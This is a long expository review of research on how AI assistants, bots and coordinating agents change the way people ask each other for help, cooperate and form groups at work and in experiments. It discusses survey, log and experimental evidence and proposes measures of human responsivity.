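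Some teams settled these questions by treating the agent as a new employee. They gave it low-stakes tasks inside their own chat, where they could correct its mistakes, and planned to allow it more freedom as it proved reliable. Where the agent took initiative from the start, people were less forgiving. One of them said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Others moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent couldn't read. That protects privacy, but colleagues outside those chats may also know less about what is going on.

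The new arrangements also had benefits. A design document that a developer had posted in the chat went unnoticed for a month, until a technical lead asked Team Agent for a good design document. The agent found this one, and the leads approved it. Finding such documents had been no one's particular job, so nobody lost a role.

Interviews like these can establish that something happened to a person and how that person understood it. They are especially useful for finding effects researchers would not have thought to measure, such as the awkwardness of declining a machine's invitation made on a colleague's behalf. But as with the "bystander effect", they don't show how common an effect is. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both positive and negative views, so the balance of opinion among the 17 participants doesn't represent the company's. Four of the 17 had used the agent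 for only a week. Participants were also relying on memory, and they worked at a technology company whose employees are unusually willing to experiment.

The researchers recommend checking such accounts against the agent's logs. The deployment produced more than 41,000 messages from people and the agent, so someone could count how often suggested meetings took place or identify who cleaned up after a mistaken comment.

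### When a change in roles is a gain

Less waiting is a gain when the wait was only a delay, like the month the design document spent unread. But if an R&D specialist no longer needs to meet with a commercial specialist, they may lose a chance to hear objections or find out what the other person is good at. Psychologists call a team's shared sense of who knows what its *transactive memory*. People build it largely by working together, so someone who gets a good answer from an AI system may never learn which colleague could have given it.

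Wider skills can make a team more robust, because several people can cover for an absent colleague. This works only if people have learned the skills themselves. If everyone depends on the same AI for commercial advice, many people can write a commercial plan with its help, but there may be no one who can write one when it is unavailable. The AI may also repeat the same mistake in every plan.

A team can find out which of these has happened by working one day without the AI system and another day without one of its members. If the team copes about as well as it used to, the new division of work has probably not much reduced its ability to cover for an absence. If it copes badly, the team may still want to keep the system, but should rotate some tasks so that people stay in practice.

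A short trial can make a change in roles look better than it is, because a team notices shorter waits immediately but may not miss having a backup until somebody leaves. A short trial can also make a change look worse than it is. In the video game experiment, the 8% loss after one round with the AI was gone five rounds later.

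## Changes in whom people ask for help

A technical specialist who can get commercial advice from an AI has one less reason to ask a commercial colleague. Such questions are small and mostly go unrecorded, but they help people get to know each other at work. People's answers to researchers suggest that AI is replacing some of these questions, but the largest study of what people with AI actually do found that they spend more time with colleagues.

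### What a question does besides getting an answer

Suppose Lena has just joined a company and asks Tom, who sits next to her, how to get a supplier approved. Tom explains and mentions that another department is already negotiating with the same supplier. Lena learns that Tom understands purchasing, and he learns what she is working on. She also owes him a favour, so he will find it easier to ask her for help next month. A chatbot might give Lena the same instructions, or better ones, but she wouldn't hear about the negotiation or build this relationship with Tom.

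These by-products can matter a lot. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1986 investigation of why Bell Labs had so many outstanding researchers. It found that the stars had built networks of people with whom they swapped ideas and help. They were no cleverer than their colleagues, although people had expected them to be.

Asking a person for help also takes up their time, and the person who asks admits to being stuck, may look less competent and feels indebted. Asking a chatbot avoids all of this, which especially helps experts who spend half their day answering questions. But owing someone a favor, though uncomfortable, also gives two people a reason to deal with each other again.

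People can also lose out when colleagues stop asking them for help. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) quotes a manager at a building materials company who said, "No one really asks me anything anymore." People now asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and he had begun to wonder what his purpose was.

The change may even affect people who don't use AI. Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker* cites an economist who thinks that people are increasingly annoyed by simple questions that a quick search could have answered. If so, asking a colleague a simple question becomes a little ruder once everyone knows that the person asking could have used AI instead.

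### Why AI could give people more to talk about

The opposite effect is also plausible. *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks* (Rizzo, 2026) points out that people have to interpret what an AI produces, check it and get others to accept it. If a chatbot tells Lena that a supplier needs two signatures, she may ask Tom whether that is still the rule. If it helps her write a purchasing plan in an afternoon instead of a week, Tom has to read the plan sooner and her manager has to approve it sooner.

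A working paper from the business school INSEAD, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, suggests two more reasons. AI may act as a "translator" that makes collaboration easier, and it may make people more valuable as sources of knowledge, so others consult them more.

Some of this extra contact is unwelcome. Chow's group discuss "workslop", badly checked AI output that colleagues have to interpret or correct. If Tom spends an hour with Lena sorting out an AI-generated plan that neither understands, a record of their working time will show an hour of collaboration but not the reason for it.

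### Evidence that people ask each other less

Chow and colleagues tested the first mechanism by giving 248 American office workers about ten imagined scenarios each (2,444 ratings). In every scenario, the participant had a presentation due that day and had done some work on it, with or without an AI. Participants rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback, on a scale from 1 to 5.

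| Task | Change in willingness to seek help when the work involved AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 |
| Getting feedback on the work | −0.26 |
| Getting reassurance about one's view | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Finding information | −0.12 (not significant) |

With AI, people wanted Sam's feedback less, by an average of 0.24 points, and felt less connected to Sam by a similar amount. The change was modest, since the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale for every task, with or without AI. Some said the AI had already given them what they needed, and one trusted its ideas more than those of coworkers.

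People's willingness to seek help depended more on whether colleagues could see them using the AI than on what the AI did. It was 0.31 points lower when they used the AI privately than when they used it in a shared workspace. The scenarios were split about evenly between the two, so by a rough calculation, willingness was 0.39 points lower with private use than without AI, and 0.09 points lower with shared use. Participants said that a colleague who could see the conversation wouldn't need the problem explained from scratch and would know that the person asking had already tried to solve it. Willingness did not differ significantly by whether the AI helped with the task or did all of it, or by whether it had access to the company's files.

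The paper also concludes that junior staff's relationships are more vulnerable than managers'. The evidence is thin, because only 21 participants were managers and the comparison uses only scenarios with AI. Junior staff were less inclined than managers to ask for help in those scenarios, but they might have been just as reluctant without AI.

The larger uncertainty is whether people would do what they said. Participants typically spent 37 seconds on a scenario, and Sam could not be busy, unhelpful or unimpressed. In a real office, AI might reduce questions to colleagues by more than the 0.24-point drop suggests, because it would spare people actual embarrassment. It might reduce them by less if people ask colleagues out of habit or because they like talking to them. The participants all used AI regularly and none distrusted it, so the result may not hold for more sceptical workers.

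Surveys can cover people's real colleagues, but they depend on what people notice and remember. In an October 2026 Harvard Business Review article, Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and three co-authors described a survey of more than a thousand desk workers. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes their main finding that the more people turned to AI instead of a teammate, the more their trust and ability to coordinate "seemed to erode". Werdmuller puts the drop at 20% or more.

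SmarterArticles gives further figures, apparently from the same survey:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI takes a teammate's place when I need quick information | 83% |
| AI takes a teammate's place for a routine chat or check-in | 37% |
| I habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues | 20% |
| Teammates come to me less because they go to AI first | 49% |

The experiment measured whether people wanted a colleague's feedback on information they had already found, with or without AI. It would have missed someone who asked a chatbot for a sales figure instead of asking a colleague. That is why the first figure only seems to conflict with the experiment's finding that AI made the least difference to people looking for information.

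The last two figures also seem inconsistent, because far more people say that their teammates have turned to AI than say they habitually do so themselves. Both could be true, because a few heavy users can stop asking many colleagues, and occasional users also ask fewer questions. But people can't see why they are getting fewer questions, and may blame AI when the real reason is a quiet month, a reorganisation or more people working from home.

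The 20% drop in trust is even harder to interpret because it probably compares people who often turn to AI instead of colleagues with people who rarely do, rather than the same people over time. If so, using AI may have weakened trust, or people who already distrusted their colleagues may have preferred to ask AI. A separate survey, reported in FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, includes the caveat that its findings "do not establish that AI use directly weakens workplace relationships".

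There is also a little behavioural evidence. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes data showing that software developers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot did more of their tasks alone. The Initiative's interpretation is that they asked the tool for help instead of their peers. That is a reasonable guess, but developers might also work alone because the tool let them finish tasks that would otherwise have needed two people.

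### Evidence that people spend more time together

The best evidence against displacement comes from Rizzo's study, which used activity records instead of asking people. It followed more than 12,000 office workers for 13 months while Microsoft Copilot reached them in stages, so people who got it early could be compared with those who got it later. Copilot increased the time people spent collaborating, across communication channels. Its users also dealt with more colleagues, and their networks became less clustered, meaning those colleagues were less likely to deal with each other.

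At the same time, users concentrated more of their collaboration on colleagues with whom they already had a strong history. It may seem strange that people could spread their contacts more widely and also rely more on old ones. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| One worker's week | Before Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time with two close colleagues | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Time with other colleagues | 4 hours, among 4 people | 3 hours, among 6 people |
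| Total | 10 hours, 6 people | 12 hours, 8 people |
| Share spent with close colleagues | 60% | 75% |

This worker spends more time with more people, but only half an hour instead of an hour with each less familiar colleague. Rizzo's findings don't show that this happened, since time with less familiar colleagues could also have grown, but more slowly. Given these findings, though, we can't judge from a rise in total contact whether weaker relationships are doing well.

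Earlier trials of Copilot had less consistent results. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), people at six firms spent 26 minutes more in meetings each week, a rise of 13%, while at firms where meeting time fell significantly, it fell by 25 minutes, or 9%. Picking out the firms with significant changes exaggerates both effects, and some of the changes may be due to chance. Still, the same tool may well lead one company to cancel meetings and another to hold more. How much a firm had used online meetings before the trial explained little of the difference, so the paper suggests that other features of the organisation determine whether meeting time rises or falls.

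*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a randomised trial at 66 firms, found that people with Copilot spent less time on email and about as much time in meetings. But for half of the workers, less than 12% of their close coworkers had access to Copilot. A person with Copilot may stop asking questions, but colleagues without it will keep asking that person. The trial also compared workers who had more Copilot users around them with those who had fewer, and the number of email threads people replied to did not clearly change in either group. Because so few coworkers had Copilot, the trial provides little evidence about companies where everyone has an assistant.

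### More communication, but a smaller share

The same data can support both sides of this argument. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) looked at activity in Microsoft's office software at several large international companies. Among people who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, or about once per working day, actions in document work, such as writing in Word, rose by 21.2% and communication actions rose by 7.1%.

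Suppose someone used to perform 100 document actions and 100 communication actions per day, and now performs 121.2 and 107.1. Communication has grown, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to 107.1 / 228.3 = 46.9%. The shares depend on the starting mix, but the percentage change in communication actions per document action does not. Since 1.071 / 1.212 = 0.88, these users performed about 12% fewer communication actions per document action than before.

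Total communication, which went up, matters more if the worry is that people will become isolated. If the worry is that colleagues will lose track of what everyone is producing, the ratio of communication to work matters more, because there is now more work to know about and less communication about each piece of it. Counts describes the result as a shift towards individual work and warns against letting AI weaken the spread of varied information.

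However, neither figure measures how many questions people asked. People read and organised less email, which may mean that they heard less from colleagues or only that they spent less time on messages they didn't need. Heavy users may also differ from everyone else. For example, somebody who takes on a big project will probably write, communicate and use the AI more, even if the AI has no effect on how much they write or communicate.

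### How both can be true

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the number of exchanges from the time they take. Suppose that each week Lena asks her colleagues ten fewer two-minute questions but spends one extra half-hour session with Tom going over a draft that an AI helped her write. Her time with colleagues rises by 10 minutes, while the number of exchanges falls by nine. Activity records would show more collaboration, and the colleagues who used to get her questions would correctly say that she had stopped asking.

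The extra half hour may be worth more than the ten questions, because Lena and Tom have to explain their reasoning to each other. But Lena spends it with one person she already knows, while the questions might have gone to six people, including some she would otherwise never talk to. This would fit Rizzo's finding about established colleagues, although people in that study also had a wider range of contacts, which suggests that they found new reasons to approach others too.

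Thirteen months is long enough to see people change their habits, but perhaps too short to see what happens when relationships fail to form. People who check AI output with a trusted colleague rely on trust they built earlier, partly by asking each other small questions. A new employee has no such trust. In the survey that FM magazine reports, 38% of respondents said that newer workers had fewer natural chances to build relationships because many routine interactions no longer happened. If they are right, total collaboration could stay steady for years and then decline as experienced staff leave. A good way to look for this would be to compare people who joined a company shortly before it introduced AI with people who joined shortly after.

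Current evidence suggests that AI probably replaces some quick questions to colleagues, and is fairly unlikely to have reduced the total time office workers spend with each other. Its effect on weaker and newer relationships is much less certain, but probably matters most for whether people know whom to ask when AI can't help.

### Systems that route questions

All of these studies concern private assistants rather than coordinating systems. Copilot answers whoever asks it and is not designed to coordinate the group. Even the shared workspace in the experiment only let colleagues see the conversation and did not direct them to one another.

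A coordinating system could do more to change who asks whom. Qadri and colleagues found that users of Google's Team Agent relied on it to connect related projects and manage the flow of information, which people used to do by asking around. If Lena asks such a system about her supplier and it answers from the company's files, she and Tom lose the same exchange they would lose if she asked a private chatbot. But the system may also alert her that another department is negotiating with the supplier. It can therefore replace one by-product of asking Tom, though not the favour or the acquaintance.

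If the system instead sends Lena to Tom, the exchange still takes place. But a router rewarded for fast, correct answers may overload Tom with everyone's questions, just as the support team's system gave Ana every hard case. It would also earn more reward by answering questions itself whenever that was quicker, since it would not be rewarded for connecting people.

The extra contact that Rizzo found may not occur with a router, a system that only passes questions along. That contact probably arose partly because people with an assistant produce more work for others to check. A router produces no drafts, so it could remove quick questions without adding reviews to replace them.

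Making the system's answers visible to the whole team might help, since people in the experiment were more willing to approach a colleague who could see what they had asked the AI. But Team Agent's work was also visible to the team, and one user noticed a "bystander effect" there. Visibility may make it easier for Lena to ask but also easier for Tom not to answer. A team could try to keep the first effect and avoid the second by having the system name one person who is expected to reply, and by varying whom it names.

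## Changes in cooperation and in who associates with whom

A system that sends Lena's question to Tom also influences whom she gets to know. Several experiments have given machines some influence over whether people cooperate, give way to each other or stay in the same group. They measured how people acted toward each other as well as how well the group performed, so they are some of the best evidence on spillovers.

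### Random moves that free a stuck group

A group can get stuck even when everyone wants the same thing. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) studies this with a colouring game. Twenty players each hold one position in a network and choose green, orange or purple. The group wins when no two connected players have the same colour. Players see only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours. Their bonus starts at $3 and falls to zero over five minutes.

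Suppose Mia and Raj are connected and both have green. Each also has one orange neighbour and one purple neighbour. If Mia switches to orange or purple, she stops clashing with Raj but starts clashing with the neighbour who has that colour. The same is true for Raj, so neither can reduce the number of clashes alone, and the clash between them remains.

Now suppose Mia's orange neighbour switches to purple for no reason. Mia now has one green neighbour, two purple ones and no orange one, so she switches to orange and no longer clashes with Raj. The neighbour may now clash with somebody else, but that person may have a free colour to switch to. A move that looks like a mistake can therefore make possible a solution that sensible moves would never reach.

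Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the 20 people with bots, without telling the others. The bots were meant to help the group finish sooner, but each controlled only its own colour and saw only its neighbours' colours. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot chose the least common colour among its neighbours. Some versions instead chose at random 10% of the time (about once every 15 seconds) and others 30% of the time (about once every 5 seconds). The bots held the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones, so the three levels of randomness and three placements made nine versions.

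Of the nine versions, only the one with bots of 10% randomness in the best-connected positions differed clearly from the all-human groups (p = 0.015). With this version, 17 of 20 groups solved the problem in time, compared with 20 of 30 all-human groups, and the median time was 103.1 seconds instead of 232.4. The result would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. But Shirado and Christakis later ran 20 more groups with this version, telling the players which positions were bots, and the solving times were similar.

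The bots also changed how people played. Without bots, people who could make a move that increased clashes did so about 4% of the time. Bots with no randomness made people less likely to make such moves, and clashes that nobody could fix alone lasted longer. Bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network. With 10% randomness, well-connected people experimented more and people at the edge experimented less. Clashes that nobody could fix alone became shorter, even between people who had no bot as a neighbour, although this may be partly because the bots' moves freed up colours elsewhere.

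People did not enjoy this help. The more random the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours' actions.

### A planner that suggests links between people

Everyone in the colouring game gains from a solution. McKee's planner learned to raise players' capital by suggesting links to make or break. Its task was harder because players in its game earn more in the short run by not helping their neighbours.

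McKee and colleagues worked out the planner's rule from the suggestions it made to human groups:

| What the two players did last round | Chance of suggesting a link if they had none | Chance of suggesting a break if they had a link |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated | 58% | 50% |
| Neither cooperated | 0% | 100% |

The middle row averages over the whole game. Early in the game, the planner often connected non-cooperators to cooperators, and later it separated them more often. It almost never left two non-cooperators connected.

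Cooperation began at an average of 69.5% across the four conditions. Over 15 rounds, it rose only under the trained planner, to 77.7%. It fell in networks that never changed and with random suggestions, and it ended at 61.2% even under a planner that grouped cooperators together.

The planner that grouped cooperators together used a strategy from *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, where bots had raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. In the planner's experiment, the strategy failed to stop cooperation from falling. A company that borrows a steering rule from a published experiment may also get different results.

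In the trained planner's networks, cooperators made up 96.7% of the dense core, and non-cooperators made up 61.2% of the sparse edge. Non-cooperators at the edge can still take without giving, but they have few neighbours to take from. In an invented example, a non-cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 per round. A cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, receives 8 × 0.10 = 0.80 and pays 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, so also earns 0.30.

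The reason non-cooperators changed their behaviour is less clear. In this example, starting to cooperate would immediately cost the non-cooperator 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 per round. It might pay off later, because the planner almost always suggests links between cooperators, but players would have had to notice this. McKee and colleagues suggest that people also wanted to be fair or to do what their neighbours did.

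The trained planner's success depended on who was connected to whom and when, rather than on its networks having many links. McKee and colleagues tested this with further groups. Cooperation fell under a planner that created a similar number of links but ignored how people behaved, and it fell much faster under one that created as many links as possible. A simple table of probabilities based on the trained planner's decisions worked about as well as the original, so applying its strategy did not require a neural network.

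All of these players were strangers, and none of the groups with a planner was later tested without it. We don't know whether people who had learned to cooperate under the planner would have kept cooperating without it or ended up like the groups in fixed networks.

### Driving without having to give way

A machine can also change cooperation by removing the problem that people were cooperating to solve. In the 2023 driving experiments, Shirado and colleagues had pairs of people drive small robot cars over the internet. The cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. Drivers earned up to $1.50 per round, depending on how quickly they reached the other end, and nothing if they crashed. Leaving the road avoided a crash but cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, so the drivers could take turns giving way.

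Some pairs had automatic steering, which swerved both cars off the road at the last moment. Its purpose was to prevent crashes, and it controlled nothing else. To see how it could also stop people taking turns, suppose that a clear run is worth 10 points, giving way costs 4 and an automatic swerve costs 3. A driver's points are then:

| The driver's choice | The other driver goes straight | The other driver gives way |
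|---|---|---|
| Give way | 6 | 6 |
| Go straight without assistance | 0 (crash) | 10 |
| Go straight with automatic steering | 7 | 10 |

Without assistance, a driver who expects the other to go straight does better by giving way, which earns 6 instead of 0. The other driver can return the favour in the next round. If they take turns, each earns an average of (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 per round.

With automatic steering, going straight always earns more (7 or 10) than giving way (6), so both drivers go straight and earn 7 each. Taking turns would still earn them 8 each on average. But drivers no longer do the favours that start this reciprocity, because the first to give way now loses a point and has to hope that the other will return the favour.

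The real drivers behaved much as this predicts. Half of the pairs could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence, with 15 pairs in each cell.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
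| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Drivers who couldn't send messages rarely took turns even without assistance, so the loss of turn-taking appeared mainly among pairs who could communicate. Automatic steering also reduced how often drivers sent a message, from 42.3% of the time without assistance to 15.3%. Drivers using it also approached each other so fast that many messages came too late to be read.

Automatic braking stopped the cars once but left drivers to decide who would give way. Among pairs without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way to the other from 34.6% to 48.6%, but turn-taking did not clearly increase. Because of this contrast, Shirado and colleagues distinguish assistance that supports people's decisions from assistance that replaces them.

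In pairs with both systems, an automatic swerve left drivers worse off than giving way, so taking turns should have been attractive again. These drivers did often give way themselves, which suggests that they understood this, but they rarely returned the favour. Shirado and colleagues think that the assistance had weakened people's sense that they shared a problem. If so, correcting the incentives may not be enough to restore reciprocity.

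However, the loss of reciprocity did not reduce drivers' earnings. Among pairs with messages, those with automatic steering drove faster and crashed less, so they earned $0.654 per round, compared with $0.558 for those without assistance. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference as a 14.7% "surcharge" that unassisted drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate. But drivers did not choose between the two conditions, so the difference doesn't show that people would be willing to pay for that chance. Drivers were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, whatever they earned.

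The experiment also tested whether the effect of automatic steering lasted after it was removed. Fifteen pairs drove five rounds with the assistance and then five without it. After the switch, they did not give way significantly more than drivers who kept the assistance. Pairs who started without assistance and then received it stopped giving way almost immediately. This suggests that assistance can suppress reciprocity faster than people can build it up. But a sample of 15 pairs could easily be too small to detect a modest recovery over five rounds. The pairs who lost the assistance had also never driven together without it before the switch, so they may never have formed a habit of taking turns, rather than having lost one.

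In the 2025 follow-up, Shirado and colleagues again found no turn-taking with automatic steering. Their results for robot cars are so close to the earlier ones that some of the sessions may be the same. The clearest new evidence therefore comes from pairs who drove virtual cars. Among them, unassisted pairs took turns in 15.3% of rounds without messages and 17.3% of rounds with them. One driver with automatic steering recalled trying to go as fast as possible and said, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". A driver without it wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

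### Help with wording and the groups people choose

Help with writing can affect who stays with whom, even though, unlike driving assistance, it doesn't change what people need from each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 557 people in the United States, run in 60 online sessions. In each session, people discussed a political topic that divided them, such as immigration or gun control. They started in groups of two to four. In each of four rounds, they talked for three minutes and could then stay, join another group or start a new one.

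In 40 of the sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages that people could send with one click, edit or ignore. In half of these, the researchers told the model to reinforce the person's opinion, "even if it is divisive". In the other half, they told it to express that opinion while acknowledging other people's and looking for common ground. For example, the first version offered someone who opposed stricter immigration rules a message criticising "fear-driven narratives". The second version offered a message that agreed that children's safety matters before making a case for migrants.

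The model controlled only these suggestions, and neither version had a goal for who should end up in which group. To see whether the groups changed anyway, Huq and colleagues calculated a sorting score, which is 1 if people group only with those who share their opinion, 0 if they mix at random, and negative if they tend to group with people who disagree with them.

| Compared with people who had no help | Help with stating one's own opinion | Help that considered others' opinions |
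|---|---|---|
| Total messages sent | Up to 37.9% more | Up to 20.0% more |
| Messages people wrote themselves | 24.2% fewer | 24.5% fewer |
| Sorting by opinion | No clear difference | Fell, by 0.135 points over the session |
| Distance between groups' average opinions | Grew faster | No clear difference |

So help that considered others' opinions led to more mixed groups. The effect of the other version is less clear. The paper's summary says that it increased clustering by opinion, but the sorting score, the most direct measure of this, did not differ significantly from that of people without help (p = 0.608). Groups' average opinions did move further apart. People also ended up with more conversation partners, because many gathered in one large group while others drifted away from it.

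About a third of people changed groups after each round, with or without suggestions, so the suggestions affected where people went rather than how often they moved. Few people changed their opinion during the session, so the groups became more mixed mainly because their membership changed.

The researchers suggest that friendly messages caused the difference. Among people who stayed in their group, those who wrote more positively tended to be in a more varied group in the next round, but the paper estimates that this held only for people who sent more than about five messages in a round. Among people who changed groups, their own tone made no clear difference. This suggests that friendly messages work mainly by making opponents willing to stay or join, and less by leading senders to seek out opponents. These are correlations, though, and a friendly mixed group may also lead its members to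 write friendly messages.

It is also unclear whether people were responding to their opponent's own friendliness or to text written by GPT-4o. Participants sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used without changing a word. Someone who stayed because an opponent seemed considerate might therefore leave once the opponent had to write without GPT-4o. However, people who received the considerate suggestions also wrote more positively in their own words than people without help, so part of the effect might last.

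The considerate version of the AI in this experiment came close to being a coordinating system because it adapted its suggestions to the people in the conversation, even though participants used it privately and nobody designed it to organise a group. An office chat tool with the same instructions could influence which colleagues choose to work together, even if its designers thought of it only as a writing aid.

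### A robot that admits weakness

*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020) reports that a robot that said very little had a welcome effect on how people talked with each other. The small humanoid robot joined 51 teams of three people. The team members built railway routes on tablets for 30 rounds, and if one of them failed a round, the whole team failed it.

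The robot controlled its own tablet and what it said at the end of each round. In some teams, it made a comment that showed vulnerability, such as admitting a mistake. In others, it made a neutral comment about the task or said nothing. Traeger and colleagues expected the vulnerable comments to make people more comfortable talking to each other. The table shows the total time people talked across all teams with each version of the robot.

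| Robot's comments | People talking to each other | People talking to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 178.4 minutes | 24.0 minutes |
| Neutral | 83.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| None | 83.1 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

The vulnerable robot got more attention than the others, but its human teammates also talked to each other more than twice as much. The neutral robot spoke just as regularly and had no such effect, so what the robot said must have mattered. All the teams had three people, which avoids the problem in the mountain rescue experiment, where the AI had taken a person's place.

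People also shared the talking more equally in teams with either speaking robot than in teams with the silent one. As the game went on, the rate at which people responded to each other rose more in teams with the vulnerable robot than in teams with the neutral one. It was unclear whether it also rose more than in teams with the silent robot.

People with the vulnerable robot described their teams as more positive and more fun than people in the other teams did, though not as more supportive. This is some evidence that teams that talked for longer were not simply distracted. Every team worked with a robot, so we can't tell whether they would have talked even more without one. *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (Sebo, Traeger and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier study of a similar robot with 35 teams, by members of the same research group. It would be useful for other researchers to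 repeat the experiment.

### Whether the older results still apply

Apart from the message suggestions, these effects came from machines that were simple even for their time. Shirado and Christakis submitted the colouring study in 2016, and McKee's planner can only suggest links in one game. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that large network experiments have mainly used simple rule-based bots rather than advanced language models.

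Researchers now run similar games with language models as the players. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), models play a cooperation game on a network after being told that their neighbours are human. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes 108 games, each with ten language-model agents that share a pool of money. These games can show how the models treat each other, but replicating the older results would require several people in each group.

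Some of the older results probably depend little on how advanced the machine is. A random move can free Mia no matter who makes it, and automatic steering removes the need to give way no matter how advanced the software is. A much more capable agent that always chose the best colour for its own position could leave a group just as stuck as the bots without randomness did.

Results that depend on words are more likely to be out of date. Models have become far stronger since GPT-4o, and people have had more practice recognising their writing. A considerate message may do less to keep an opponent in the group once people assume an AI wrote it. A robot that admits a mistake may also seem less disarming to people who have heard many chatbots apologise.

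### Adding or removing occasions to respond

The best single predictor of the direction of these effects seems to be whether the machine gives people more or fewer chances to respond to each other. Automatic steering removed the moment when one driver had to give way, and turn-taking disappeared. Automatic braking gave drivers more time to react to each other, and they gave way more. The robot's comments gave people something to talk about, and the bots' random moves gave stuck players a reason to try a new colour. This would also explain Team Agent's "bystander effect", where a reaction from the agent made a colleague's reply seem unnecessary.

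But more interaction does not by itself increase cooperation or bring groups closer together. The planner that created as many links as possible gave players more neighbours, and cooperation collapsed. When people had help stating their own opinions, they sent more messages to more partners, but the groups moved further apart. It also matters what people encounter in these interactions and whether they can respond sensibly. In McKee's game, players make one choice that applies to all their neighbours, so they can't stop helping a free-rider without also ceasing to help everyone else, unless the planner suggests breaking that link. In a network with every possible link, players therefore have many reasons to respond to their neighbours but can't respond to one without affecting the rest.

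So it is easier to predict harm when a machine removes such occasions than benefit when it adds them. Even the prediction of harm rests mainly on the driving experiments, because none of the other machines took away something people had been doing for each other. It also fits known results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

A direct test would give drivers automatic steering in only some rounds, chosen at random and announced in advance. If the explanation is right, pairs should go back to taking turns in the rounds without it. If they stop taking turns altogether, occasional assistance is enough to break the habit, and a coordinating system that intervenes only now and then could do as much harm as one that is always on.

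## Measures of coordination between people

To find out whether a machine gives people fewer occasions to respond to each other, researchers have to count those occasions. Team scores and total message counts don't help, because they mix what people do with each other and what they do with the machine. A useful record shows who sent each message or took each action, who responded, when, and what it was about. Researchers can then separate interactions between people from those involving the machine. They should keep the machine's interactions in the record, since these often explain changes elsewhere, but exclude them when measuring how people coordinate.

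### Conversation

The simplest measure is each person's share of the messages or speaking time. To see how evenly people share the talk, researchers can calculate

$$E = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln k}$$

where $p_i$ is person *i*'s share of the messages that people sent and *k* is the number of people. *E* is 1 when everyone sends equally many and 0 when one person sends them all. Three people who send 40, 10 and 10 messages score 0.79. But two people who each send 30 messages to the machine and none to each other score a perfect 1, so evenness can't show whether people answer each other.

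Responsivity comes closer to that. It belongs to a method that Dowell, Nixon and Graesser (2018), in *Group Communication Analysis*, developed using online discussions among 2,429 learners. Software represents the meaning of each message as a list of numbers, based on which words tend to occur together in a large collection of texts. It then scores the similarity of any two messages, from about 0 for unrelated messages to 1 for identical ones. Person *a*'s responsivity to person *b* is

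$$r(a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{\tau=1}^{w} c_\tau$$

where $c_\tau$ is the average similarity between *a*'s messages and the messages *b* sent $\tau$ places earlier. If *a* never wrote exactly $\tau$ places after *b*, $c_\tau$ is zero. The researcher chooses the window *w*.

Take a four-message exchange. Lena asks whether the launch could move to May. The machine replies that this would give the testers three more weeks. Tom says three weeks is enough for the testers, and Lena answers that May works if the testers agree. Suppose the window is two messages and the software finds these (invented) similarities:

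| Later message | Earlier message | Places apart | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's reply | Lena's question | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tom's comment | Machine's reply | 1 | 0.6 |
| Tom's comment | Lena's question | 2 | 0.2 |
| Lena's answer | Tom's comment | 1 | 0.4 |
| Lena's answer | Machine's reply | 2 | 0.4 |

Tom's responsivity to Lena is (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.10, because he never wrote directly after her. The other scores follow in the same way, and a person's overall responsivity is the average across everyone else in the group:

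| Who responds | To Lena | To Tom | To the machine | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tom | 0.10 | – | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Machine | 0.25 | 0 | – | 0.125 |

Lena and Tom each have an overall responsivity of 0.20, but their average responsivity to each other is 0.15, compared with 0.25 to the machine. Social impact, the average of a column, is even more misleading here. Lena's is 0.175 and Tom's is 0.10, so she seems to have more influence. Between the two of them, however, Tom has more influence, because he responded to Lena less than she responded to him.

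Published studies usually report only overall scores. Choi and colleagues compared 37 teams of two students and an AI with 37 all-human teams. Students with an AI had an average responsivity of 0.092, compared with 0.080 for students in all-human teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the mountain rescue experiment, students with an AI scored about a third lower than students without one. Neither result shows how students responded to each other. An average of 0.092 could mean that students scored 0.092 toward both teammates, or 0.050 toward the other student and 0.134 toward the AI. Researchers who already have the transcripts could show which by publishing the scores for each pair.

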